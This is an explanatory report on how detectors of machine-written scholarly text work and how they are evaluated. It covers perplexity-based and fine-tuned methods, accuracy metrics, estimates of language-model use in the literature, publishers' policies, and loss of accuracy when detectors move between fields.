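# Detecting machine-written scholarly papers, and why detectors trained in one field often fail in another

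## What does a detector of machine-written papers try to establish, and how does it work?

A detector of machine-written text is a program that scores how likely it is that a language model composed a passage's wording. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly predicting the next word and picking one from its predictions. Publishers, conference organisers and researchers run detectors on journal articles, conference submissions and peer reviews. A text's generator is the model that wrote it, and a text is AI-generated if a model composed its wording, whoever supplied the ideas.

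A field is a scholarly discipline, such as physics or economics. A domain is the kind of text used to train or test a detector, defined by field, genre, source and file format together. Physics abstracts and physics peer reviews, for example, belong to the same field but different domains. The distinction matters because detectors often score almost perfectly in the domain they were trained on and much worse in another.

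### From nonsense papers to fluent ones

The first machine-written papers to trouble publishers were gibberish. In 2005 three MIT students, Jeremy Stribling, Dan Aguayo and Max Krohn, wrote SCIgen, a program that generates fake computer-science papers, with graphs and citations, by randomly filling sentence templates with terms such as "Byzantine fault tolerance". According to MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals*, a conference with loose standards accepted one as a non-reviewed paper, and the publishers IEEE and Springer later had to remove more than 120 SCIgen papers from their sites. Cabanac and Labbé (2021), in *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*, built a detector for such papers and found 243 at 19 publishers. They estimated that there were 75 per million papers in computing. Publishers had formally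 retracted 12 of the 243 and silently removed 34, but left the other 197 online without a warning. Some of the papers had genuine references, which suggests that someone was using them to inflate citation counts.

In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) collected odd phrases in which near-synonyms had replaced the words of established technical terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence, "irregular timberland" for random forest and "flag to clamor" for signal to noise. They suspected that the papers' writers had misused software for translating, rewriting or generating text. A detector can search for these phrases with a plain list. *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, by Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues, describes a public screener that checks about 130 million articles for more than 7,000 suspect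 expressions.

Lists are of little use against a generator that uses the correct terms. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, which wrote fluent English, and published a detector alongside it. Cabanac and colleagues ran that detector on 389 abstracts from *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, an Elsevier journal where tortured phrases clustered, and 81% scored 0.9 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Among 139,236 abstracts from Elsevier articles of 2021, 3% scored that high. They also tested 50 abstracts from well-edited applied-mathematics journals, and none reached 0.9. When they used Google Translate to translate the same 50 abstracts into Chinese and back, a fifth reached 0.9, although nobody had changed what the abstracts reported.

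In 2022, Rodriguez, Hay and colleagues wrote in *Cross-Domain Detection of GPT-2-Generated Technical Text* that they knew of no documented case of a published paper containing text from a neural language model. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Soon afterwards, Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* described searches of the literature for stock phrases that ChatGPT often uses, and the results suggested that the literature had changed.

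### Four questions behind one score

A reader could tell at a glance that a paper was machine-written, that SCIgen had produced it, that its content was worthless, and that no honest author could have submitted it. With more fluent generators, each of these judgements has to be made separately, though it is easy to go on treating them as one.

A detector's score bears directly on provenance, meaning who or what composed the wording. The score is still an inference from the text, since the detector has no record of how it was written. Model attribution goes further and identifies which model generated the text. This is generally harder than detection, as Rodriguez and colleagues note in their review of earlier work, and it requires a detector with a separate output for each candidate model.

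A paper is sound if its claims are true and its methods are adequate to them. A provenance score is not evidence for or against soundness. Cabanac and colleagues said that abstracts flagged by the GPT-2 detector might be scientifically sound, and they read the suspicious papers themselves before calling for retractions. They found stolen images and references to literature that does not exist, which discredited the papers regardless of the detector's score. Bradley Emi and Max Spero of Pangram Labs, a company that sells a widely used detector, warn in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) against using detection to establish whether a text is factual, because people also write falsehoods.

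A detector's score does not by itself show that an author broke a rule, because policies on AI use differ. For its 2026 track of position papers, which argue for a view, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) allowed authors to use AI in the research but required that people write the text, with AI "used only for copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". The conference's main programme had a different policy. The same file with the same score could therefore deserve desk rejection (rejection by editors or chairs before peer review) in one track and be acceptable in the other. Showing a breach also requires establishing which uses of AI produce high scores and which of those uses the policy forbids.

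Las Vergnas (2026), in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, makes the more radical complaint that provenance is the wrong thing to look for. He imagines one researcher who has a language model construct an argument and accepts the result unexamined, and another who works out the same argument in a long and critical exchange with the model. Both then ask the model to write it up and receive identical wording. No program that reads only the final text can tell the two researchers apart, however finely it divides the text or however many categories it uses. The argument is valid, but it is narrower than the title suggests. It shows that a detector's score can't be treated as a measure of intellectual work, but it is no objection to a venue whose rule concerns only the wording, since that rule treats both researchers alike. Las Vergnas accepts that a detector may still classify provenance very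 accurately.

### Between human-written and AI-generated text

Provenance is also a matter of degree. AI-polished text, which a person wrote and a language model then reworded while keeping the content, falls between text that a person wrote unaided and text that a generator composed from a single instruction. The NeurIPS chairs drew up a finer scale when they checked what their detector reacts to. They counted proofreading and light copy-editing as clearly permissible. They classed heavy line editing, reorganising paragraphs, translation, and drafts that pass back and forth between a person and a model as borderline. They ruled out generating a passage from a one-sentence plan, having a model change the claims or the reasoning, and making small human edits to a passage that a model had written.

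Researchers choose different points on this scale at which to call a text "machine-written", and they do not always say which. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, mostly obtained their machine texts by giving a model the first 30 tokens of a human text and letting it continue. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *On the Generalization and Adaptation Ability of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, built a large academic dataset by asking models to act as an editor and polish a human text, so much of what they label machine-generated is AI-polished text in the sense just defined. A detector's success on one of these datasets does not show how well it would do on the other. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, reviewed the definitions in use and concluded that many benchmarks contain a hidden assumption about what counts as AI text. In their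 own tests, no detector performed best under all the definitions and datasets.

The commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram both label texts as human, mixed or AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) helps show how reliable the "mixed" label is, because it includes essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. It reports that the "AI" label wrongly flagged very few essays. Counting GPTZero's "mixed" label as AI use, and accepting its low-confidence verdicts, raised the rate of wrong flags about tenfold. Separate tests are needed to measure how well any detector can distinguish AI polishing from AI generation.

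### Zero-shot detectors

A zero-shot detector measures how predictable a text is under an existing language model. It needs no labelled examples of human and machine writing.

The model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Glimpse* (2024) gives a small example: after the word "President", the model puts 0.37 on "Joe", 0.24 on "Biden" and 0.11 on "Donald". The natural logarithms of these numbers are −0.99, −1.43 and −2.21, so the less expected the word, the further its logarithm lies below zero. For a text $x$ of $L$ tokens, the simplest score is the average over all positions:

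$$\text{average log-likelihood} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_{<i}$ is everything before position $i$. The negative of this quantity is the log-perplexity, which measures how surprising the text is. Generators favour probable words, so their text tends to have lower perplexity than text written by people.

Raw perplexity makes a poor detector, however, because it also depends on the subject. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. If a chatbot is asked for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, its answer will put "capybara" and "astrophysicist" close together. The request makes that combination predictable, but a detector that scores the answer without the request will give it a high perplexity and classify it as human-written. A usable score has to compare the perplexity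 of the text with the perplexity expected at each point in it, and the two best-known zero-shot detectors do this in slightly different ways.

Fast-DetectGPT, the method of Bao and colleagues, computes what they call the conditional probability curvature:

$$d(x) = \frac{\log p(x) - \tilde{\mu}}{\tilde{\sigma}}$$

The first term, $\log p(x)$, is the log-likelihood of the whole text, summed over positions without dividing by $L$. To get the other two terms, the program finds which tokens the model might have drawn at each position, given the same preceding words. $\tilde{\mu}$ and $\tilde{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-likelihood of such random draws. A positive $d$ means that the writer chose likelier words than the draws would have given on average.

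Suppose that a text has 25 positions, and that at each one the model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three possible words. The expected log-likelihood is then −22.4, with a standard deviation of 2.8. A text that uses the most likely word 20 times, the second most likely 4 times and the least likely once has a log-likelihood of −17.3. This is about 1.8 standard deviations above the expected value, so its curvature is about 1.8. If the counts are 15, 7 and 3 instead, the log-likelihood is −23.0 and the curvature is −0.2. In experiments by Bao and colleagues, human passages clustered around 0 and machine passages around 3. An earlier method, DetectGPT, compared each text with about a hundred slightly altered copies, each of which required a separate run of the model. Fast-DetectGPT needs only one run if the same model both samples the alternative words and scores the text, and it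 was about 340 times faster in their timing test.

Binoculars, the method of Hans and colleagues, divides where Fast-DetectGPT subtracts, and it brings in a second model:

$$B(x) = \frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}_{M_1}(x)}{\log \text{X-PPL}_{M_1,M_2}(x)}$$

$$\log \text{X-PPL}_{M_1,M_2}(x) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{v} M_1(v \mid x_{<i})\,\log M_2(v \mid x_{<i})$$

The numerator is the log-perplexity of the text under one model. The denominator, the cross-perplexity, runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary and measures how unlikely one model's predictions are under the other on the same text. It provides a baseline for how unpredictable the text is because of its subject alone. By default, the two models are Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text, whereas for curvature a high value does, so *CrisisFake* (2026) flips the ratio's sign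 before comparing Binoculars with other detectors. The capybara passage, which GPT-4 wrote, had an unusually high perplexity, but its ratio was 0.73, well under the cut-off of 0.901, so Binoculars classified it correctly.

The two formulas are closely related. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ were the same model, the cross-perplexity term would be that model's entropy, its average uncertainty about the next token. Bao and colleagues point out that their own numerator is log-likelihood plus entropy when a single model is used throughout. In the invented case, the two writers would get ratios of 0.77 and 1.02. Both methods remain standard points of comparison. *SPADE* (2026), for example, runs them with newer pairs of models from the LLaMA and Qwen families.

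An editor does not know which generator an author may have used, so in practice a detector gets its probabilities from a stand-in model. This works to the extent that language models resemble one another. Using a stand-in also limits what the score means. Hans and colleagues describe theirs as a prediction of how likely it is that a similar language model could have produced the text, which does not establish that one did. For example, Emi and Spero mention that perplexity-based detectors classify the Declaration of Independence as machine text, because it was in the models' training data and they therefore assign a high probability to every word.

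### Fine-tuned detectors

The other main kind of detector learns from examples. Its builder starts with an encoder, a language model such as BERT or RoBERTa that turns a passage into a list of numbers $h$, and adds a classification head, a small final layer that turns those numbers into a probability:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training uses texts with known labels, $y = 1$ for machine and $y = 0$ for human. For each text, the builder computes the loss $-[\,y\log\hat{y} + (1-y)\log(1-\hat{y})\,]$, which is large when the detector gives the wrong label a high probability, and adjusts $w$, $b$ and the encoder's weights to reduce it. For model attribution, the head has one output per generator. A single perplexity score cannot be extended this way, which is largely why zero-shot scores work so poorly for identifying generators.

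What the detector learns then depends on the examples. If the human texts are restaurant reviews and the machine texts are essays on climate, the detector can separate them by topic and learn nothing about authorship. To prevent this, Emi and Spero pair each human text with a "synthetic mirror", a machine text on the same topic and of about the same length. For a student's essay, they first prompt a generator for a title, then for an essay with that title. They also remove openings such as "Sure, here is an essay", because the detector would otherwise learn to look for them. Such an opening is a mild case of a formatting artefact, a difference between human and machine texts that comes from how somebody assembled the dataset, not from who wrote the words.

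When the developers added randomly chosen examples, accuracy levelled off at around 40,000 texts per domain, because most texts are easy to classify and training on more of them doesn't improve the detector. So they trained a first version and ran it over a pool of about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier to find texts that it wrongly took for machine writing. They generated a machine-written mirror of each, added both to the training set and trained the detector again, repeating the process for as long as the results kept improving. The share of human texts wrongly flagged fell from 2.29% to 0.02% over all domains, and from 1.54% to 0.04% for scientific papers.

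Effort of this kind separates a current commercial detector from early ones, such as the fine-tuned classifier that OpenAI withdrew in 2023 because its accuracy was too low. But the principle has not changed. A fine-tuned detector still learns whatever differences happen to distinguish its two sets of training text, and its builder cannot easily find out what those differences are. Zero-shot scores largely avoid this risk.

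### From windows to a whole paper

A paper is too long to judge in one piece, so a detector usually cuts it into windows, stretches of text that it scores separately. Someone then has to turn many scores into one. NeurIPS, working with Pangram, used windows of roughly 250 to 350 words, flagged a window when its probability exceeded 0.75, and took the percentage of flagged windows as the paper's score:

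$$P = 100 \times \frac{\text{number of flagged windows}}{\text{number of windows}}$$

A score of 100 means that the detector flagged every window. As the chairs acknowledge, this does not mean that a machine wrote every word. Users of the same detector may also calculate the percentage differently. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) also uses Pangram to report a percentage of windows, but it counts every window not labeled "Human Written", so windows with intermediate labels raise a book's score.

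Rodriguez and colleagues, who worked with paragraphs, set out two ways of combining the scores $s_i$, according to what one wants to know. The fraction of a document that is machine-written they estimate by the share of paragraphs with a score above 0.5. The probability that at least one paragraph is machine-written is

$$1 - \prod_{i}(1 - s_i)$$

if one treats the paragraphs as independent. Take a paper with ten windows, one scored 0.9, one 0.6 and the remaining eight 0.05. The rule that NeurIPS used gives it 10%, the share above 0.5 is 20%, and the probability of at least one machine-written window comes out at 97%. All three figures are correct answers to their own questions. The last is dangerous as a basis for accusations, since in a long paper a few small errors are enough to push it up, and Rodriguez and colleagues tried leaving out very short paragraphs, where false alarms were most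 frequent.

### Thresholds and measures of accuracy

A threshold is the score above which the user flags a text as AI-generated. Suppose that a conference tests a detector on 1,000 papers of known origin and, at some threshold, obtains these invented counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Human-written | 9 | 891 | 900 |

The detection rate is the share of AI-generated papers that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of human-written papers that it flags, here 9 of 900, or 1%. Lowering the threshold might raise the detection rate to 92% but also raise the false positive rate to 5%, so an editor learns very little from a detection rate without the false positive rate. The chance that a flagged paper is human-written depends on both rates and on the share of submissions that are AI-generated.

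Macro-F1 combines both kinds of error into one number. For the AI-generated class, precision is the share of flagged papers that are AI-generated (80 of 89, or 0.90) and recall is the detection rate (0.80). F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.85. The same calculation for the human-written class gives 0.98, and macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.92. Macro-F1 is preferable to accuracy when one class is much larger, because a detector that flagged nothing would be right about 900 papers in 1,000, an accuracy of 90%, but would have a macro-F1 of 0.47.

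AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. The table's papers form 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, and if the machine text scores higher in 88,200 of them, the AUROC is 0.98. Random guessing would give 0.5. Researchers like the measure because it reflects how well the scores separate the two groups, regardless of the threshold. But an editor has to choose a threshold, and Hans and colleagues argue that AUROC and F1 alone are inadequate for this purpose. The most serious harm comes from wrongly flagging human text, and they found that AUROC was often unrelated to the detection rate when they held the false positive rate below 1%. They report detection rates at a false positive rate of 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000.

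These figures apply only to the kinds of text on which they were measured. A test is in-domain when it uses the same kind of text as the training and out-of-domain when it uses another kind. The generalisation gap is the in-domain score minus the out-of-domain score. If the detector in the table, trained and tested on physics abstracts, fell from a macro-F1 of 0.92 to 0.70 on economics abstracts, the gap would be 0.22. Part of such a loss may come from the threshold, which will flag too many human-written economics abstracts if they tend to score higher than human-written physics abstracts. In that case, recalibration, which means resetting the threshold on human text from the new domain, can bring the false positive rate back down. Recalibration doesn't change the order of the scores, so it cannot raise the AUROC. Where the scores of human and machine texts overlap in the new domain, a stricter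 threshold flags fewer human texts but misses more machine-written ones.

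## Why do journals and conferences want such detectors?

Editors and conference chairs receive more papers than they can find people to read, and fluent prose no longer helps them much in deciding which papers deserve the time. They therefore consider using detectors, even though at any usable threshold a detector will wrongly flag some human-written papers.

### Submissions and reviewers

The clearest figures come from arXiv, a free repository of preprints, which are papers made public before or without peer review. Boboris's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions therefore roughly doubled in eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer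 moderators.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv began limiting each person to two submissions per calendar month and three active at a time, with rejected papers counting toward the limit, according to Avasthi (2026), who opposes the rule. Boboris explains that moderators used to rely on there being a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and that AI tools have made that limit unclear. She calls the new rule a stopgap. It did not reduce total submissions in its first month, when arXiv received 42,000 new papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

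Not every field has seen such growth. *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv*, a blog post by paulgp, compares growth rates before and after AI tools became common. Machine-learning papers grew by 18% a year both from 2022 to 2024 and from 2024 to 2026. Growth clearly accelerated only at SSRN, a repository of working papers in the social sciences and law. Submissions to the American Economic Association's journals also rose, but this was partly a return to pre-2019 levels. By comparison, a doubling in two years means growth of about 40% a year, and Avasthi notes that submissions to arXiv's artificial-intelligence category grew more than sixfold in that time. arXiv's moderators do have far more submissions to handle, but the growth is very uneven, so an economics editor can't infer much about their own journal's submissions from arXiv's total.

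Machine learning conferences have the worst shortage of reviewers. In 2025, NeurIPS had 21,575 valid submissions to its main track and 20,518 reviewers. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) collected nearly four reviews per paper for its 2026 meeting. At that rate, each NeurIPS reviewer would have had to write about four reviews. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) requires nearly every paper to have an author who reviews other submissions. This provides enough reviewers, but some of them would not have volunteered, and they can have a language model do the work. Library Learning Space (2026) reported in March that ICML had rejected 497 papers, about 2% of its submissions, because their authors had broken its rules on AI use when reviewing other people's work.

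### Paper mills and cheap papers

Some of the extra papers are worthless. In its *wrap of 2025* (2025), the engineering repository engrXiv reports a dramatic increase in AI-generated spam from about the middle of 2025, when the tools became able to produce engineering text that would pass a casual glance. By the end of the year, its moderators were declining roughly half of all submissions.

Journals face the same problem from paper mills, businesses that fabricate research papers for money. Alice Black, who heads research integrity at Australia's CSIRO Publishing, told Kovac (2026), in *Fake papers, flawed research and AI*, that the mills are doing this "at increasing scale", though she gave no figure. Adrian Barnett, who studies peer review at the Queensland University of Technology, described an experiment with a colleague in which AI took a couple of prompts and thirty minutes to produce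 a paper he considered publishable.

A detector of machine-written prose would catch only part of this problem. Barnett also found that 135 published papers relied on three dubious datasets from Kaggle, a data-sharing website, and people may have written every word of such papers.

### Do language models raise authors' output?

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on whether researchers produce more papers after adopting language models, in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, SSRN and the biology repository bioRxiv, leaving out the core AI subfields so that the boom in AI research would not distort the result. They dated each author's adoption to the first abstract whose word statistics matched those of a language model, then compared the author's output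 before and after adoption with that of similar authors who had not adopted. Adoption was associated with an increase in output of 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN.

Kusumegi and colleagues do not present these figures as causal. An author who posts ten papers gives the detector more chances to find machine assistance than one who posts two. A productive period may therefore cause an author to be counted as an adopter, which would make adoption seem to explain the productivity. The study also relies on abstracts and cannot tell which co-author used the model. The association held when they varied the detection method and the threshold, but its size changed. All the data predate the more capable models of the last two years.

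Kusumegi and colleagues also measured the complexity of each abstract's language, based on sentence and word length, and checked whether the preprint had appeared in a peer-reviewed venue by June 2024. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to have been published if they showed no signs of machine assistance, but less likely if they did. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for the 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024. Editors had long used careful prose as a rough sign of careful work, but it now misleads them about machine-assisted papers, which are becoming more common. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely on authors' reputations and institutions instead. A detector's score is another tempting substitute, although it shows only who composed the wording.

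### Counting excess words

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) estimated how common machine assistance is in the literature as a whole without running a detector on any paper. They borrowed the idea from studies of excess mortality, which compare deaths in a pandemic year with the number expected from earlier years. They studied 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research.

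For each word they computed $p$, the share of 2024 abstracts that contain it, and a projection $q$ from the last two years before ChatGPT could have had an effect:

$$q = p_{2022} + 2\max(p_{2022} - p_{2021},\,0)$$

For example, if a word appeared in 2.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 2.2% in 2022, the formula extends the rise of 0.2 percentage points a year and projects 2.6% for 2024. If the word actually appeared in 6.0% of abstracts that year, the excess gap $\delta = p - q$ is 3.4 percentage points and the excess ratio $r = p/q$ is 2.3. For a word in decline, the formula projects no further fall, which keeps the estimates cautious.

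The ratio of observed to projected frequency identifies rare words such as "delves", which was 28 times as frequent as projected. Common words are easier to find by the gap between the two frequencies; "potential", for example, appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than projected. From 2013 to 2019, no word had a gap above one percentage point. The COVID-19 pandemic produced up to 190 excess words in a year, nearly all of them content words such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". In 2024 there were 454 excess words, of which 379 were style words, mostly verbs. A new research topic would be unlikely to make scientists in every speciality write "underscores" and "showcasing".

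Kobak and colleagues then measured sets of words together. Let $P$ be the share of 2024 abstracts with at least one word from a set, and $Q$ the projected share. The gap $\Delta = P - Q$ was 13.6 percentage points for a set of 291 rarer style words and 13.4 for a separate set of ten common words, including "additionally", "crucial" and "insights". Averaging the two, they estimated that a language model had processed at least 13.5% of abstracts, or at least 200,000 papers a year.

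It is a minimum because many processed abstracts contain none of the chosen words, and others would have contained one anyway. A little algebra makes the point. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of processed abstracts and $c$ the share of those that contain a marker word. If the remaining abstracts follow the projection, then

$$P = (1-\alpha)\,Q + \alpha c \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta = \alpha\,(c - Q)$$

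Since $c$ is at most 1, the gap is at most $\alpha$. The argument fails only if the remaining abstracts stop following the projection, for instance because people pick up "crucial" from machine text and use it themselves. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate this borrowing from direct use, but they expect borrowing to have a much smaller and slower effect.

The minimum share of processed abstracts was about 5% for the United Kingdom and Australia, about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan, 7% for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* together, and 41% for computational papers from China. These differences may not reflect differences in use. Native speakers may use language models just as often but be better at noticing and deleting the models' odd words. Prestigious journals also publish more slowly, so their 2024 abstracts may have been written when fewer researchers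 used language models. "Processed" covers everything from polishing to generation, so the 13.5% is not an estimate of the share of papers that AI generated.

### Estimating a mixture

Unlike Kobak and colleagues, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use examples of machine text in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*. They treat a body of literature as a mixture of human and machine-modified sentences, and estimate the proportions that best explain the words in it.

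They first count how often each word occurs in sentences from papers of 2020. To obtain the machine counterpart, they have a model reduce a human paragraph to an outline and then write the outline up as a paragraph again, so that the content stays nearly the same and only the wording changes. Each sentence $x$ then has a probability $H(x)$ under the human word frequencies and $M(x)$ under the machine ones. The estimate is the share $\alpha$ of machine-modified sentences that makes the observed collection most probable:

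$$\hat{\alpha} = \arg\max_{0\le\alpha\le 1}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\big[(1-\alpha)H(x_i) + \alpha M(x_i)\big]$$

Suppose the word "intricate" occurs in 2% of human sentences and 10% of machine sentences. If it occurs in 3.6% of the sentences in a new collection, the estimated machine-written share is 20%, because $(3.6-2)/(10-2) = 0.2$. The full method makes this estimate using the entire vocabulary at once.

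To test their method, Liang and colleagues mixed sentences from 2022 papers with machine-modified ones in known proportions from 0% to 25%. The estimates were always within 3.5 percentage points of the true share. They then applied the method to 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024. By the end of that period, the estimated share of machine-modified sentences in abstracts had reached 22.5% in computer science, 18.0% in electrical engineering, 8.9% in *Nature* and its sister journals, and 7.7% in mathematics. The method already gave 2% to 3.5% for these groups in November 2022, before ChatGPT could have affected the papers, so a few points of each later figure are error. In computer science, the estimates were higher for first authors who posted more preprints, for shorter papers, and for papers that closely resembled another paper.

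Having a model proofread the abstracts raised the estimate by only about one point, so the estimate mostly reflects heavier rewriting. The figure from Kobak and colleagues would include any polishing that leaves marker words behind. Theirs also counts abstracts rather than sentences, so the two figures shouldn't be expected to match.

### Why a total can be reliable when single verdicts are not

Suppose a marker word occurs in 10% of human abstracts and 30% of machine-processed ones, and a fifth of all abstracts are machine-processed. The word will then appear in 14% of all abstracts. Only 6 of those 14 percentage points come from machine-processed abstracts, so an editor who accused every author using the word would be wrong more often than right.

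10,000 such abstracts are enough to estimate the share that is machine-processed. Their rate is 4 points above the human rate, and the two kinds of text differ by 20 points, so the estimate is 4 divided by 20, or a fifth, which is correct. The standard error is about 1.7 percentage points. It would be 17 points with 100 abstracts, and the calculation is useless for a single abstract. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) likewise compares language technology papers from 2019 and 2026 as whole collections, and acknowledges that one cannot know how much of any given recent paper a language model wrote.

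Analysing more texts cancels only random errors. If human authors change their habits, or if the machine examples differ from what scientists get out of their tools, the errors all lean in the same direction, and a million abstracts remove them no better than a thousand. This is why the checks on texts from before ChatGPT matter so much. Even a sound estimate of the total amount of machine wording is little help in judging the research itself. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), which draws on about 2.5 million full papers, therefore examines the papers' range of topics and organisation as well as their language.

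### Review papers on arXiv

In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting computer science review and position papers that had not passed peer review, citing the prevalence of machine-written ones as one reason. It published no figures, but Elazar and Antoniak (2026) provided some in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written*. They sorted papers into reviews (including position papers) and others, and analyzed the titles and abstracts with the mixture estimate, which they call Alpha, and Pangram's commercial detector.

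When they tried Alpha on computer-science papers from 2020 to 2022, it put the machine-written share at 1.9% for ordinary papers and 13.1% for reviews. Practically all of this was error, and the error was about seven times larger for one genre than for another within the same field. Elazar and Antoniak corrected for it with a standard formula from epidemiology:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{measured share} - \text{false positive rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false positive rate}}$$

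If the detection rate were perfect, a measured 30% among reviews would shrink to 19%. Pangram flagged none of the older papers and needed no correction. The results for computer science were:

| Share estimated to be machine-written | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Alpha (corrected) | 12.9% | 28.2% |
| Reviews, Pangram | 7.4% | 43.3% |
| Other papers, Alpha (corrected) | 6.2% | 18.9% |
| Other papers, Pangram | 2.7% | 23.3% |

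Both methods show a steep rise and a higher share among review papers. Their estimates of the share differ considerably, and the Pangram figures count even the verdict "Possibly AI" as machine-written. Testing only abstracts also inflates the estimate. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged only 57.9% of them again. Adjusting for this lowers the 2025 shares to 26% of review papers and 16% of other papers. This check can only lower the estimate, because it leaves out papers with a human-written abstract and a machine-written body.

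The counts weaken the case for arXiv's policy on reviews. Reviews are a small part of the total, so Elazar and Antoniak estimate only 4,783 machine-written reviews in 2025, against 26,801 other machine-written papers. The policy would also affect some subjects much more than others, since reviews make up nearly half of the papers in "Computers and Society" and only 2% or 3% in computer vision. Their data do not include papers that moderators had already rejected, so the share among submissions is probably higher.

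### The reviews of ICLR 2026

Reviewers use language models too. In November 2025, Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University received reviews of his ICLR submission that were wordy and full of bullet points, and that asked for analyses reviewers in his field don't normally request. He offered a reward on social media to anyone who would scan all the conference's submissions and reviews. Max Spero of Pangram replied the next day, and the company screened 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews, which ICLR makes public (Miryam Naddaf, "Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI," *Nature*, 2025).

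*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) describes how Pangram classified the reviews with EditLens, a model that sorts text into five classes: fully human-written, lightly, moderately or heavily AI-edited, and fully AI-generated. EditLens classified 15,899 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. AI text appeared less common in the papers. Pangram scored them in segments, after removing formatting that might have raised the scores, and 9% had more than half of their text flagged.

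The company that measured this sells the detector, but it did run a useful control. On the ICLR 2022 reviews, written before ChatGPT, EditLens labelled none as fully AI-generated and mistook a human review for a heavily edited one about once in 10,000. At that rate, 75,800 human reviews would yield about eight such errors, so they cannot account for 15,899. However, the control does not test the boundary between "heavily edited" and "fully AI-generated". A reviewer who read the paper, noted six objections and had a model write them up might land in either class, and the 2022 data contained no such reviews.

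ICLR permits help with language but treats a review written entirely by a model as a possible breach of its code of ethics, so the boundary between the two matters. It also requires disclosure and holds reviewers responsible for what the model writes. Emi found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and concludes that reviewers were letting the model judge the papers as well as write the reviews. That is plausible, but reviewers who use AI to save effort may also be more lenient to begin with.

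### Authors who write in a second language

Many of the authors behind these percentages have a good reason to use a language model. More than 80% of indexed scientific journals publish in English, according to *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, and researchers who learned English later in life are at a disadvantage when writing papers, answering reviewers and advancing their careers. Liang and colleagues describe the dominance of English as a tax on these scientists. The gains in output that Kusumegi and colleagues measured fit this account. Depending on the repository, output rose by 43.0% to 89.3% among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and by 23.7% to 46.2% among authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Names are a crude guide to anyone's first language, but one would expect this pattern if the models were removing a disadvantage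 that native English speakers don't have.

Avasthi goes further and argues that AI-assisted work remains human science as long as people choose the questions and judge the results. On this view, a sudden rise in submissions partly reflects research that language barriers or lack of time used to hold back, and arXiv treats that research as a nuisance by imposing its cap. The argument has some force against reading a high estimate of AI use as a measure of misconduct, but less against editors who must sort the papers, since Kusumegi and colleagues found that the most elaborately worded machine-assisted papers fared worst with reviewers.

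Second-language authors also suffer more from detector errors. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors mistook language learners' writing for machine text, and a study by Lepp and Smith in which peer reviewers took words like "delve" as a sign that the author was not a native speaker. Some authors now remove such words before they submit, which is easiest for those with the best English. A venue that allows AI polishing but flags signs of it will therefore tend to flag the second-language authors it meant to help.

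## How much accuracy is lost when a detector moves to another field?

Researchers measure the loss directly by training a detector on texts from one field and testing it on texts from another, changing as little else as possible. Liu and colleagues ran the largest such experiment on academic writing and found that the loss depends on the detector's task. When the detector only had to tell human from machine text, its accuracy usually fell only a little in a new field and fell more with a new generator. When it also had to name the generator, its accuracy fell a great deal in a new field.

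### The MGT-Academic dataset

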